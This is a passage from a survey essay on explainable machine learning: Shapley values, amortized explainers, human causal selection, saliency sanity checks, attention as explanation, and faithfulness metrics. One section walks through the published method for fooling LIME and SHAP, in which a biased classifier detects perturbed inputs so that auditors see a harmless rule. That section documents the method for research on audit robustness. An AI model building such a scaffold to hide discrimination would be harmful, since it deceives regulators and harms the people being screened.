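The same holds for B, so the scores are ½ and ½ for both models. But removing one input changes the output only in the first model.

Let A be high debt, B a missed payment, and 1 a refusal. A lender of the first kind refuses only people who have both problems, so an applicant with both can reverse the refusal by fixing either one. A lender of the second kind refuses people who have either, so an applicant with both who pays off her debt will be refused again. These two applicants would receive identical explanations, each correct as a Shapley value, and could not tell from the scores whether fixing one problem would be enough.

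*Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) describes a Shapley value as the average amount by which a feature makes a set of features more sufficient for the output. Averaging hides whether the feature is necessary for the output, which is a separate question. It can also hide how much the output changes when an input changes. *Shapley Sets* (2023) uses the model X₁ + 2X₂X₃, where each input averages zero and equals 1 in the case being explained. All three inputs have a Shapley value of 1, although a small change to X₂ or X₃ changes the output twice as much as the same change to X₁.

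LIME's weights for the two-input models depend on σ. If the variant without either A or B counts for almost nothing, each input gets a weight close to 1 in the first model and close to 0 in the second. These weights correctly show the effect of removing one input, but they make the only two inputs the second model uses look irrelevant. If all four variants count equally, every weight is ½, as with SHAP.

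An extra number can separate the two models. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, split each score into a main effect and a share of the *interaction*, the part of the output that depends on two features together. In the first model A and B have main effects of 0 and an interaction of +1. In the second they have main effects of 1 each and an interaction of −1. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) likewise notes that individual Shapley values cannot reveal such synergy or redundancy. The remedy makes explanations longer, though. A model with 100 features has 4,950 pairs, and somebody then has to select among those. (Later theorems set broader limits on what any list of scores can convey.)

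People seem to find the equal split natural. Lundberg and colleagues described to 34 online workers a model in which a patient's disease risk rises from 20 to 80 only when fever and cough occur together. When the workers were asked to divide the 60 points between the two symptoms, the most common answer was 30 each. In similar earlier tests with 30 and 52 people, Lundberg and Lee found that participants' answers agreed with SHAP much more than with LIME or a third method, DeepLIFT.

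One of those earlier tests shows how little that agreement establishes. A sickness score was 5 with fever or cough alone, 2 with both and 0 with neither. For a patient with both, each symptom has a Shapley value of +1, the average of the 5 points it adds if it comes first and the 3 it subtracts if it comes second. A doctor reading those values would surely expect curing the cough to lower the patient's sickness score, but it would raise the score from 2 to 5. The participants saw the whole model and judged how to divide the credit. Almost everyone who receives such an explanation sees only the Shapley values, but nobody tested what such a reader would conclude about the model.

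### Making the scores cheap enough to use

Computing Shapley values exactly means running the model on every subset of the features. The loan model has only 32 subsets, but an image cut into 196 patches has about 10⁵⁹. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the problem is NP-hard in general, though decision trees are an important exception for one form of v. Tree SHAP, Lundberg and colleagues' algorithm for trees, follows all subsets down the branches at once and can explain a prediction by 1,000 trees with 100 features in 0.08 seconds.

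For other models, explainers estimate the scores. The simplest way is to draw some random orders, add the features one at a time in each order, record how much each feature changes the output, and average each feature's changes across the orders. Twelve orders for the 196 patches take 2,353 runs of the model. This is possible but slow if every user is to get an explanation, and the scores vary with the orders drawn.

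A faster approach is to train a second neural network to predict the scores. Researchers call this *amortized* explanation, because most of the computation happens once, during training. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, trained such a network without giving it any correct Shapley values. They trained it to minimise the same weighted loss as Kernel SHAP, averaged over many inputs. The trained network explained 1,000 images in 0.04 minutes, while Kernel SHAP took 454 minutes on one set of images and 1,090 on another. Training took 694 minutes for the first set and 146 for the second, so on the first set the network saves time only after about 1,500 images. On tabular data, the sampling methods needed between 200 and 2,000 runs of the model per case to match FastSHAP's accuracy.

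Another option is to train the network on rough estimates. *Stochastic Amortization* (Covert, Kim and colleagues, 2024) showed that random errors in the training scores do little harm because they cancel out across many inputs, but that the network learns systematic errors. Its network for images was about as accurate as Kernel SHAP with 10,000 to 40,000 samples per image, although the training scores used roughly a tenth as many samples. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes a similar explainer for text classifiers, trained on scores from the most stable sampling method available.

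A fast explainer adds another approximation between the reader and the model. *GRAIL* (2026), which explains models of heart recordings and other time series, still trains its fast explainer with the FastSHAP loss and treats speed as a trade-off with faithfulness. Its network learned nothing and gave average scores unless it received the position of each moment in the recording as an extra input. A network that is accurate on average can also be badly wrong about one person's case, and that person would have no way to tell.

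Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024), in *Selective Explanations*, tried to catch those cases. (Their "selective" refers to choosing which inputs deserve more computation, and has nothing to do with choosing reasons for a reader.) The method has three stages:

1. It estimates how unreliable the cheap explanation of each input is. One way is to train 20 copies of the explainer from different random starts and measure how much their scores disagree. The other is to train a single extra network to predict the explainer's error.
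2. It accepts the cheap explanation for the inputs that look safest, for example 80% of them.
3. For the rest it runs a sampling method and blends the result with the cheap explanation. It sets the blend in advance, separately for each level of estimated unreliability, to bring the error as low as possible.

The warning signal worked much better on some data than on others. Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured the rank correlation between the error predicted by the extra network and the true error, where 1 would be a perfect match in order. It was 0.93 for a classifier of toxic text, 0.77 for one of Yelp reviews, 0.69 for a table of census data, and only 0.23 for data on news articles. On the news data, disagreement among the 20 copies had a higher correlation, 0.43, but training and running 20 networks takes a lot of computation.

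In the paper's first version, accepting only the half of the inputs that looked safer cut the average squared error from 0.032 to 0.007 for toxic text, but only from 0.032 to 0.025 for news. Using extra computation on a fifth of the Yelp reviews reduced the error of the worst 5% of explanations by about 30%. In one review, the blended explanation restored the phrase "not amazing", which the low-compute explainer had missed.

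"Error" in all these figures means distance from carefully computed Shapley values. A fast explainer with no error would still give each input ½ in both two-input models.

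## What research on human explanation says about choosing causes (2017 to 2021)

LIME and SHAP rank features by their effect on the output, regardless of who is asking. Philosophers and psychologists had long studied how people choose what to mention when explaining things to each other, but few AI researchers had used that work. In *Explainable AI*, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) reviewed the reading list for a workshop on the subject. Of the 17 papers that were actually about explainable AI, 11 cited no experimental research on human explanation, and only one based its method on such research. The LIME paper also cited none, although Miller and colleagues praised LIME's inventors for running their own experiments.

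### Finding the causes and choosing among them

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) draws on more than 250 social science publications to describe what explainable AI had missed. He distinguishes between finding the causes of an event, selecting a few of them to tell, and telling them to another person in conversation. Showing someone the whole chain of causes is therefore not enough to explain the event to them. In his view, most explainable AI had dealt only with finding causes, which is often the easiest part because the program's workings are open to inspection. This is truer of a rule-based system such as MYCIN than of a neural network.

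People select causes because even small events have too many to list. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky wrote a story of a few paragraphs about a Mr Jones who dies when a truck hits his car on the way home. Another psychologist, Denis Hilton, charted the causal chain and found over 20 events and 30 causes, all relevant to the accident.

Readers of the story nonetheless tended to pick the same few causes. Kahneman and Tversky asked them to imagine being Mr Jones's family and to finish a sentence beginning "If only". In one version he had taken an unusual route to enjoy the view, and in the other he had left a little early. Readers tended to imagine changing the unusual event in their version, although in both versions the truck driver was a teenager on drugs. Readers who imagined being the teenager's family more often changed something the teenager had done.

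The philosopher John Stuart Mill thought there was no scientific basis for picking out one cause as the explanation. Germund Hesslow replied much later that people choose too similarly for the choice to be arbitrary. But people might agree only because they share a habit, and someone designing an AI system also needs to know whether there is a good reason for the habit.

### The difference from what the listener expected

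People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened rather than something else. Philosophers call what happened the *fact* and the alternative the *foil*. A *contrastive explanation* addresses both. Miller and colleagues use the example of a man who opens a window "because he was hot". This doesn't answer a questioner who expected him to turn on the air conditioner, since being hot is a reason for that too, or one who wonders why the woman sitting closer to the window didn't open it.

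The philosopher Peter Lipton turned this into a rule, the Difference Condition, which says that the explainer should cite a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the history of the foil. The choice of foil can therefore decide between causes that are tied in the model. Suppose the refused loan applicant asks why the lender approved her neighbour, who has the same postcode, income and job tenure, but average debt and no missed payment, and so scored 0.55. The answer is the debt and the missed payment, because the postcode lowered both scores equally. If she asks instead about a colleague who scored 0.53, and who also missed a payment but has average debt and an average postcode, the answer is the debt and the postcode.

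People seem to explain things by contrast. In an experiment by Seth Chin-Parker and Julie Cantelon, some participants described robots and others explained why the robots belonged to a category. Those who described the robots mentioned more features, while those who explained concentrated on features that set one category apart from another.

Following this rule also makes sense because a cause common to both cases cannot explain the difference between them. It can save work too, because the explainer need not find every cause. But people often leave the foil unsaid. Lipton showed that reading "Why P?" as "Why P rather than not P?" doesn't help, because a full answer would again have to list all the causes. Miller suggests using the normal case as the default, so that a system explaining a glaucoma diagnosis would compare the patient with typical people who don't have the disease. Some philosophers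 deny that every question has a foil, and a person who is merely curious may want a full explanation.

### Abnormal causes

The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because it had faulty seals and because there was oxygen in the atmosphere. Hilton and Ben Slugoski argued that people name the seals as the cause because oxygen is present at every launch, whereas most shuttles do not have faulty seals. Miller points out that the oxygen was a known cause and the seals only a likely one, so certainty has little influence on which cause people name.

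One good reason for this preference is that the listener already knows about the oxygen, and conversation generally goes better when people don't say more than they need to. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2013) describes two more reasons from earlier work: abnormal causes are often the right things to correct, and a cause that makes a difference in normal circumstances is likely to matter again elsewhere.

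"Normal" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen, and people shift between the two meanings. Halpern and Hitchcock cite experiments in which people were more likely to call an action a cause if it broke a policy or seemed morally wrong. People were also more likely to say that somebody caused a bad outcome if they thought badly of that person. Citing a policy violation may at least show what to fix, but blaming people one dislikes seems to have no such justification.

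### Intention, control and reliable causes

Hilton and colleagues asked participants to rate explanations of events such as an accident on an icy road. The water on the road came from somebody spraying it deliberately, somebody spilling it by accident, or a storm. Participants rated the deliberate act as the best explanation and the storm as the worst.

Control has a similar effect. Vittorio Girotto and colleagues told participants about a Mr Bianchi, who comes home late to find his wife unconscious, and she later dies. He was late because he had stopped at a bar and because of three events outside his control, such as unusual traffic. When asked what they would undo, participants overwhelmingly chose the stop at the bar, wherever it came in the order of events. In another version, an asthma attack forced him to stop, and participants were less inclined to undo that.

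Citing a person's choice as a cause makes sense when the purpose is to assign blame or prevent a repetition, but less sense when the purpose is to explain what a model computed. The loan model subtracts 0.12 for a missed payment whether the applicant spent the money or her bank lost the transfer. Emphasising the missed payment because it looks deliberate would add a judgement of her that is not part of the model's calculation.

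People also have reasons to prefer causes that are necessary, sufficient or robust. Miller illustrates necessity and sufficiency with a species of beetle that grows long wings only at certain temperatures, and only if it has one of two mutations. Lipton's view implies that the temperature explains a beetle's long wings better than its mutation does, because the temperature was necessary but either mutation would have worked. James Woodward favours causes that are sufficient by themselves, so a third mutation that lengthened the wings at any temperature would be an even better explanation. A *robust* cause would still have had its effect if other conditions had been somewhat different.

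Knowing whether a cause is necessary or robust is useful because removing a necessary cause prevents the effect, and a robust cause lets people predict the effect in new cases. Miller's discussion of these two properties consists mainly of arguments, so it supports them better as reasons for choosing a cause than as descriptions of how people choose.

### A measure of responsibility

Necessity comes in degrees, and Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, give a formula for it. The responsibility of a cause for an outcome is

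1/(N + 1)

where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause alone. Anything that isn't a cause scores 0. If a candidate wins a vote 6–5, any one of the six supporters could have reversed the result, so N is 0 and each has a responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before one supporter's vote became decisive, so each has a responsibility of 1/6.

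The formula distinguishes the two-input models that had identical Shapley values. Each input has a responsibility of 1 in the model that needs both, because removing either changes the output, and 1/2 in the model that needs only one. Halpern (2014) makes the same point in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* with a forest fire that might need both lightning and a dropped match, or only one of them.

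For the refused loan, suppose that the only possible changes are to reset harmful features to average:

| Feature | Reset this first, and the feature becomes decisive | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | Missed payment or postcode | 1/2 |
| Missed payment | Debt ratio | 1/2 |
| Postcode | Debt ratio | 1/2 |
| Short job tenure | Nothing makes it decisive | 0 |

This rules out one factor but leaves three tied. It also doesn't show that only the debt was sufficient by itself to make the applicant fail. If we keep her income and debt and make everything else average, she still fails with 0.43. If we keep the missed payment instead of the debt, she passes with 0.56, and if we keep the postcode instead, she passes with 0.58.

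Responsibility scores depend heavily on which changes we allow. If income could rise without limit, it would have a responsibility of 1, since a far higher income alone would have won approval. If income could fall to average, job tenure would be decisive in one odd case. With average debt, no missed payment and average income, she would score 0.47, and average job tenure would raise that to exactly 0.50. This case needs three other changes, so job tenure would have a responsibility of 1/4 under Chockler and Halpern's definition. The later definition of a cause that Halpern and Hitchcock use excludes this case, because the refusal must also survive any subset of those changes, and resetting only the debt and the missed payment would get her approved.

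Some evidence suggests that people judge responsibility in roughly this way. Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado had teams count triangles in pictures, with each team winning or losing on its combined accuracy. Miller reports that a version of Chockler and Halpern's formula was better than two rival models at predicting how participants divided responsibility. Chockler and Halpern deliberately left out a person's intentions and what else the person could have done, so the formula does not measure moral responsibility.

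### Breaking the tie

Halpern and Hitchcock show why no formula of this kind can fully account for people's causal judgements. In their example, an assassin decides not to poison a man's coffee, a bodyguard puts an antidote in it anyway, and the man survives. Either the assassin's restraint or the antidote was enough for survival, just as either lightning or a match may be enough for a fire. Most people would call the lightning and the match causes of the fire, but deny that the antidote saved the man. Since the pattern of dependence is the same in both cases, Halpern and Hitchcock attribute the difference in judgement to what people consider normal.

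Their solution is to rank the imagined situations in which the outcome would have been different. A cause ranks as high as the most normal situation that shows its effect. The applicant's refusal has two such situations with the fewest changes:

- Her debt and payment record are average, but she keeps her postcode.
- Her debt and postcode are average, but she keeps the missed payment.

If missed payments are rare among applicants and postcodes like hers are common, the first situation is more normal. The debt and the missed payment then tie for first place, above the postcode. For a lender whose customers often miss payments but rarely live in such postcodes, the order would be reversed. Neither situation ranks above the other without some judgement about which feature is more unusual.

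What she could change can mean either what she could have avoided or what she can still change. The participants who imagined Mr Bianchi not stopping at the bar were considering what he could have avoided, and by that standard the missed payment may come first. But she cannot undo that payment now, whereas she can still pay down her debt, which she must do under either pair of changes. Advice about her next application should be based on what she can still change.

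### From criteria to a bank of questions

Mittelstadt and colleagues brought the argument for selection to researchers working on algorithmic accountability. They observed that explanation interfaces often emphasise the features with the most weight, and argued that relevance should also depend on the recipient's interests and expectations. Liao and Varshney (2022) write in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* that Miller's point about contrast inspired many researchers to work on counterfactual explanations.

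A more practical approach is to ask what users want to know and choose a method to match. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, did this with a "question bank". (This is Sarah Miller, not the author of the review.) They started from the questions that existing methods could answer, then interviewed 20 designers and other practitioners at IBM about what users of their products asked. The result had more than 50 questions in nine categories. Six of the categories concern how the model behaves, and in the loan case they might look like this:

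| Category | Example | Methods that can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| How | How do you score applicants in general? | Overall importance of each feature, or a decision tree that imitates the whole model |
| Why | Why did you refuse me? | LIME or SHAP, or similar applicants with the same result |
| Why not | Why didn't you approve me, as you did my neighbour? | Contrastive features, or typical approved applicants |
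| How to be that | What is the least I could change to get approved? | Counterfactual explanation |
| How to still be this | What could change without costing me my approval? | Rules that guarantee the same result |
| What if | What if I moved house? | A chart of how the output varies with one feature |

The other three categories cover the training data, the model's performance, and what its output means or is for. None of the attribution methods addresses these categories.

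Matching questions to methods determines the form of an explanation but only part of its content. An applicant who asks what to change should get a counterfactual, but nothing in the table determines whether it should mention her missed payment or her postcode. Liao and Varshney also note that "why not" and "how to be that" questions are easy to confuse. Someone surprised by a result may want a comparison, while someone hoping to reverse it needs to know the smallest or most practical change that would do so.

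*Questioning the AI* relied on designers' memories of what users had asked, whereas *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (2021) describes interviews with users themselves. For a system that predicted adverse events in healthcare, the researchers asked nine doctors and research nurses what questions the AI would have to answer to be useful, why they wanted to know, and what a good answer would look like. Asking why could help with selection, because a doctor choosing a treatment and one checking for an error need different facts in answer to "Why is this patient at risk?" *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) found that many papers merely mentioned the question bank and only a few had used it to investigate what users needed.

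### Should a system copy human habits?

Some human preferences in explanation are plainly errors. Tania Lombrozo described a patient to participants whose symptoms could come from one disease or from several at once. Many participants chose the single disease even when, according to the figures they were given, the combination was more likely. They preferred the combination only when it was much more likely. A diagnostic system that copied this preference would mislead doctors with diagnoses that seemed natural to them.

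People also tend to explain things by their inherent features and overlook outside circumstances. In the loan case, someone explaining the refusal might mention the applicant's debts but not that the lender had recently raised its pass mark. Each statement would be true, but the selection would make the refusal look like entirely her own doing.

Halpern and Hitchcock respond to this sort of worry by separating causal dependence from judgements of normality. Whether one thing affects another is an objective matter, which researchers can test by changing the first and watching the second. Judgements of normality affect only which of the real causes is ranked first. This separation guards well against inventing causes, but an explanation can still mislead by leaving causes out.

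Halpern also points out that whoever builds the causal model could remove almost any unwelcome cause by choosing a convenient standard of normality. He answers that people can dispute the choice. If a seat belt breaks in a crash, for example, a court can ask whether the belt met the legal standard before calling its failure a cause of death. A lender could likewise publish the group of applicants it treats as normal, and an auditor could challenge that choice. This works only if someone outside the lender can see the standard and has the means to contest it. Mittelstadt and colleagues therefore want explanations to be part of a dialogue in which people can dispute whether a decision was justified.

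Ignoring people's habits in choosing causes wouldn't remove the bias either. Someone given a list of 50 scores will still pick out a few, probably by the same habits, and the system won't influence which ones. It seems better to adopt the criteria that have a reason behind them, such as contrast and robustness, and drop those that reflect dislike or a preference for simple stories.

Miller goes further, suggesting that when the aim is to win trust or encourage some good action, a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better. That would put plausibility ahead of faithfulness, and selection doesn't require it, since an explainer can choose among true causes alone. He also assumes that when a system explains its own decision, the causes are known with certainty. With an opaque model, the explainer often has only a surrogate model's estimate of the causes, and if that estimate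 is wrong, even a well-chosen selection from it will be wrong.

Leaving out some causes has drawbacks even when the causes given are true. Todd Kulesza and colleagues gave people song recommendations with explanations that varied in *soundness*, how correct they were, and *completeness*, how many of the underlying causes they gave. As Miller reports it, people understood the recommender best when its explanations were both sound and complete, but the balance of costs and benefits was worse. People liked sound but incomplete explanations least and asked for more clarification when they received them.

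## Tests of whether an explanation matches the model (from 2018)

Ribeiro and colleagues could directly check LIME's explanations only on models small enough to read. From 2018, researchers looked for tests that would work on any model, and several popular kinds of explanation did badly on them.

### Heatmaps that ignored the model

Explanations of image classifiers are often *saliency maps*, heatmaps meant to show which pixels mattered most. People had tended to judge these maps by eye. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared several of them with the output of an edge detector, which traces the outlines in a picture without using a trained model. Some of the maps looked very similar to the edge detector's output.

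They then proposed two tests. A neural network passes its input through layers of calculation, and training sets the numbers, called *weights*, that govern each layer.

- **Random weights.** They replaced the trained weights with random numbers, starting at the layer nearest the output and working back to the input. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change as this destroys the learning.
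- **Random labels.** They shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a second network until it had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. On new images it could only guess. They then compared its maps with those of a properly trained network.

They ran the first test on Inception v3, a large network that classifies photographs, and on small networks that classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They ran the second test only on the small networks.

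| Method | How it scores a pixel | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How much the output changes when the pixel changes slightly | Passed |
| GradCAM | A similar measure taken at a late layer, which gives a coarser map | Passed |
| Guided Backpropagation | Like the gradient, but it discards negative values on the way back through the network | Failed |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM multiplied by Guided Backpropagation | Failed |
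| Integrated Gradients | Gradients added up along a path from a blank image, times the pixel's own value | Mixed |

Guided Backpropagation's maps stayed the same no matter how many layers of the network were randomized. Integrated Gradients' maps lost their original pattern of positive and negative scores almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but a viewer could still make out the bird in the photograph several stages later because the method multiplies by the image.

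Adebayo and colleagues give the example of a medical scan. If a map stays the same after somebody assigns the diagnoses at random, the map can't explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

The results depend partly on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. On these tasks, both Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient passed a modified version of the test. Perhaps the maps of trained and untrained networks look alike when an image contains only one object because there is little else to highlight.

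Passing these tests is weaker evidence than failing them, because a method can pass both while producing only noise. For example, a method that used the network's weights only to seed a random number generator would pass because it would produce a different map for every network. Researchers still use the tests as an initial check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies the random-weights test to a newer type of image model.

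### The dispute over attention

Many text models contain an *attention* mechanism, which gives each word a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and bases the answer on the weighted average. Because the weights are part of the model's own calculation, they seemed better than a separate explanation method, and researchers had often presented them as showing which words mattered.

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested whether attention weights explain the predictions of models that read a text word by word. It first compared the weights with two other measures of a word's importance, the word's gradient and the change in output when the word was deleted. The rank correlation between attention and gradients (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation) was about 0.44 for film reviews and 0.07 for one class of newsgroup posts. The two other measures agreed with each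 other more closely than either agreed with attention.

Jain and Wallace then altered the attention weights while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. For one scathing film review, the model put most of its attention on the word "waste". They found another set of weights that emphasised "was" instead, and the output was still 0.01, firmly negative. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed the output by 0.006. In most of their datasets, they could often find weights that differed from the originals almost as much as possible but changed the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. The main exception was hospital records of patients whom the model judged diabetic. A few words probably determine that judgment, and moving attention away from them did change the answer.

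Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that this search was too easy. The film reviews in the data have 179 words on average, so Jain and Wallace had about that many weights to adjust and only one output to keep unchanged. Jain and Wallace also chose new weights separately for each review, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that finding a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false.

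Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested a model that gave every word equal weight. On two sets of news texts, it did almost as well as the model with learned attention. They dropped those datasets because attention that a model doesn't need can't explain much. They then successfully trained whole models to copy the original's outputs while attending to different words. On film reviews, one of these "adversaries" had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.905, against 0.902 for the original, though its attention weights were almost as different from the original's as possible.

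They also gave each model's weights to a much simpler model that looks at words one at a time, and measured how well it then did:

| Source of the weights | Film reviews | Film sentences | Diabetes | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.863 | 0.812 | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.888 | 0.817 | 0.699 | 0.920 |
| Original attention model | 0.905 | 0.824 | 0.753 | 0.931 |
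| Adversary | 0.700 | 0.592 | 0.503 | 0.932 |

The original weights beat the ones the simple model had learned. The adversary's weights were worse than no weighting at all on both film datasets, though on the anaemia dataset they had stayed closer to the original's. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that trained attention captures something real about which words matter. That seems right, but the table measures how useful the words are to a different model. It doesn't show that the original model relied on them, and the successful adversaries are a good reason not to assume it did.

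One likely cause of the mismatch is that such a model mixes each word with its neighbours before it applies attention, so a high weight at "waste" is a weight on a blend of the whole phrase. Jain and Wallace's results fit this explanation. When they used a simpler model that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention weights and gradients on film reviews rose to about 0.67.

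Later work tried to improve attention as an explanation more than to settle the argument over whether it is one. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes a test by Serrano and Smith, who deleted words in order of importance and measured how soon the model's decision changed. Multiplying each attention weight by its gradient gave a better order than attention alone. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists several redesigned attention mechanisms, and notes that other researchers had questioned the need for attention as an explanation when methods designed for that purpose already existed. Attention is still used this way in *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), which predicts which laws apply to a court case and presents the sentences with the most attention as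 the explanation. It checks the explanation by removing those sentences to see whether the prediction changes.

### A racist classifier with an innocent explanation

The tests described so far are meant to find accidental failures, but someone might also want an explanation to fail. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) imagined a company that wants to use a discriminatory model and knows that a regulator will inspect it with LIME or SHAP.

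LIME and SHAP learn about a model by running it on altered copies of a real case, and many of those copies describe people who could hardly exist. The attack takes advantage of this:

1. Take a biased classifier. For two of the datasets, Slack and colleagues used one that decided by race alone, and for the third, by gender alone.
2. Make altered copies of real cases, as LIME or SHAP would.
3. Train a detector to tell the real cases from the copies. They used a random forest of 100 trees.
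4. Build a combined classifier. If the detector takes a case to be real, the biased classifier decides. Otherwise, a harmless rule decides, based on some feature unrelated to race or gender.

Real people get the biased decisions, while the explanation tool mostly sees the harmless rule. Slack and colleagues tried this on records of 6,172 criminal defendants (the COMPAS data), on crime figures for 1,994 US communities, and on 1,000 German credit applicants. With a single harmless feature, the results were:

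| | Defendants | Communities | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on LIME moved the top score off race or gender | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Attack on SHAP did so | 84% | 100% | 85% |
| Version built for LIME made the same decision as the biased classifier | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Version built for SHAP did so | 91% | 75% | 80% |

For one defendant, LIME gave race a weight of −0.42 before the attack. Afterwards, it gave race a weight of 0.0, and the 0.42 had shifted to the harmless feature.

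SHAP was harder to fool. When the harmless rule used two features together, the attack removed race from first place for only 67% of the defendants and 71% of the communities. SHAP's scores have to add up to the output, and Slack and colleagues think this tends to spread credit over several features when no single one stands out. The version of the attack built for SHAP also failed to match the biased classifier on up to a quarter of real cases.

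The attack has other weak points. A classifier built to fool LIME didn't fool SHAP, so the company has to guess which tool the regulator will use. These classifiers were also so crude that comparing their decisions across racial groups would have revealed the bias without an explanation tool. The danger is greater for someone who sees explanations but not the overall pattern of decisions, such as a single refused applicant. Researchers were still working on defences years later, as in *SHLIME* (2025).

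### Deleting the words that supposedly mattered

A more direct check is to delete the parts of the input named in the explanation and see whether the model's answer changes. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for comparing rationales, turned this check into two standard measures. Let m(x)ⱼ be the probability that model m gives to its predicted class j for the text x, and let r be the rationale.

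comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x without r)ⱼ

sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r alone)ⱼ

Comprehensiveness is how far the model's confidence falls when the rationale is removed, so a high score is good. Sufficiency is how far confidence falls when only the rationale is kept, so a low score is good, despite the name.

Suppose a model is 0.90 sure that this review is negative: "A dull film and a waste of two hours, though the music is good." Here are three possible rationales, with invented figures:

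| Rationale | Confidence without it | Comprehensiveness | Confidence with it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "waste" | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| "dull", "waste" | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| "music" | 0.93 | −0.03 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

"Waste" is enough for the prediction by itself, but it is an incomplete rationale because "dull" keeps the model confident when "waste" is removed. Only the second rationale does well on both measures. A rationale consisting of the entire review would get a perfect sufficiency of 0, so comparisons are fair only between rationales of similar length.

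These measures can separate the two models from the earlier section that have identical Shapley values. Both models take inputs A and B, and the rationale is A alone. In the model that needs both inputs, removing A changes the output from 1 to 0, and so does keeping only A. Both measures therefore equal 1, which means that A was necessary but not enough. In the model that needs only one input, the output stays at 1 in both cases, so both measures equal 0, which means that A was enough but not necessary.

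For methods that score every word, an evaluator removes the highest-scoring few per cent of words, then larger percentages, and averages the resulting drops in the model's confidence. Researchers call this average the *area over the perturbation curve* (AOPC).

DeYoung and colleagues assembled seven datasets, with average text lengths from 16 to 4,761 tokens (words or parts of words), in which people had marked the evidence for the right answer. They tested plausibility separately from faithfulness, by measuring how much a rationale overlapped with the human markings. They left open which measure was best and said that measuring faithfulness needed more research.

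### Broken inputs, and attempts to repair the test

Removing "dull" and "waste" from the review leaves "A film and a of two hours, though the music is good." The model was probably never trained on a sentence like this. If its confidence falls, the missing words may have mattered, or the model may just handle garbled text badly. The attack on LIME and SHAP also exploited the fact that altered inputs often don't resemble real data.

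Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, blanked out the pixels of photographs in order of importance and recorded how fast a classifier's performance fell. It fell faster when they chose the pixels at random than when they followed GradCAM. By this test, random scores would be the better explanation, but the more likely reason for the result is that scattered blank pixels spoil a whole photograph, while GradCAM's blanks sit together in one patch.

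*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced a remedy called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Rank the pixels of every image by the explanation method's scores.
2. Blank out a given share of the top-ranked pixels in the training and test images.
3. Train a new model on the altered images. Repeat this five times, since training involves chance.
4. Compare the new models' accuracy with the original's. A large drop suggests that the method had found important pixels.

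The new models are trained on inputs with blank patches, so the blanks alone no longer lower their accuracy. In a test on artificial data, the informative features were the last quarter to be removed, and accuracy held steady until then.

Some well-known methods did badly on real images. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on a set of small photographs. When pixels were removed in the order given by Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation or a version of SHAP for neural networks, accuracy didn't drop until 70% of them were gone. GradCAM did much better.

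Unlike ordinary deletion, ROAR tests models on the kind of inputs they were trained on, but these are new models rather than the original. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that the results therefore reflect which features are informative in the *dataset* more than which ones the original model used. Suppose our lender's model relies on postcodes, and the data also record which branch each applicant visited. With postcodes removed, a new model could learn to use the branch and be just as accurate. ROAR would then suggest that postcodes were unimportant, although they contributed to the original applicant's rejection. The paper that introduced ROAR acknowledges that when features are completely redundant, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed.

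ROAR also seems to favour smooth maps. In the 2021 experiment on small photographs, a method with fine-grained maps scored slightly worse than GradCAM, but blurring its maps closed the gap. The 2026 workshop version of *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps in both ROAR and a related test, ROAD. Blurring a map adds no information about the model, so a test that rewards blurring is measuring something besides faithfulness.

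Sun describes two proposals for text. In 2023, Zhao and Aletras suggested altering the list of numbers that represents a word instead of deleting the word, which gives the model a less unnatural input. In 2025, Edin and colleagues proposed normalising AOPC, because the range of possible scores differs from model to model. Suppose the best and worst orders of deletion give 0.5 and 0.1 for one model, and 0.9 and 0.3 for another. An explanation that scores 0.4 on the first is three quarters of the way up that model's range, (0.4 − 0.1) / (0.5 − 0.1). One that scores 0.5 on the second is only a third of the way up, even though its raw score is higher.

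Neither change removes the basic problem. Sun warns that such tests can produce inputs unlike the model's training data, remove useful context, or detect only one kind of dependence. Sun recommends using them as specific diagnostic tests alongside other checks.

### Three assumptions behind the tests

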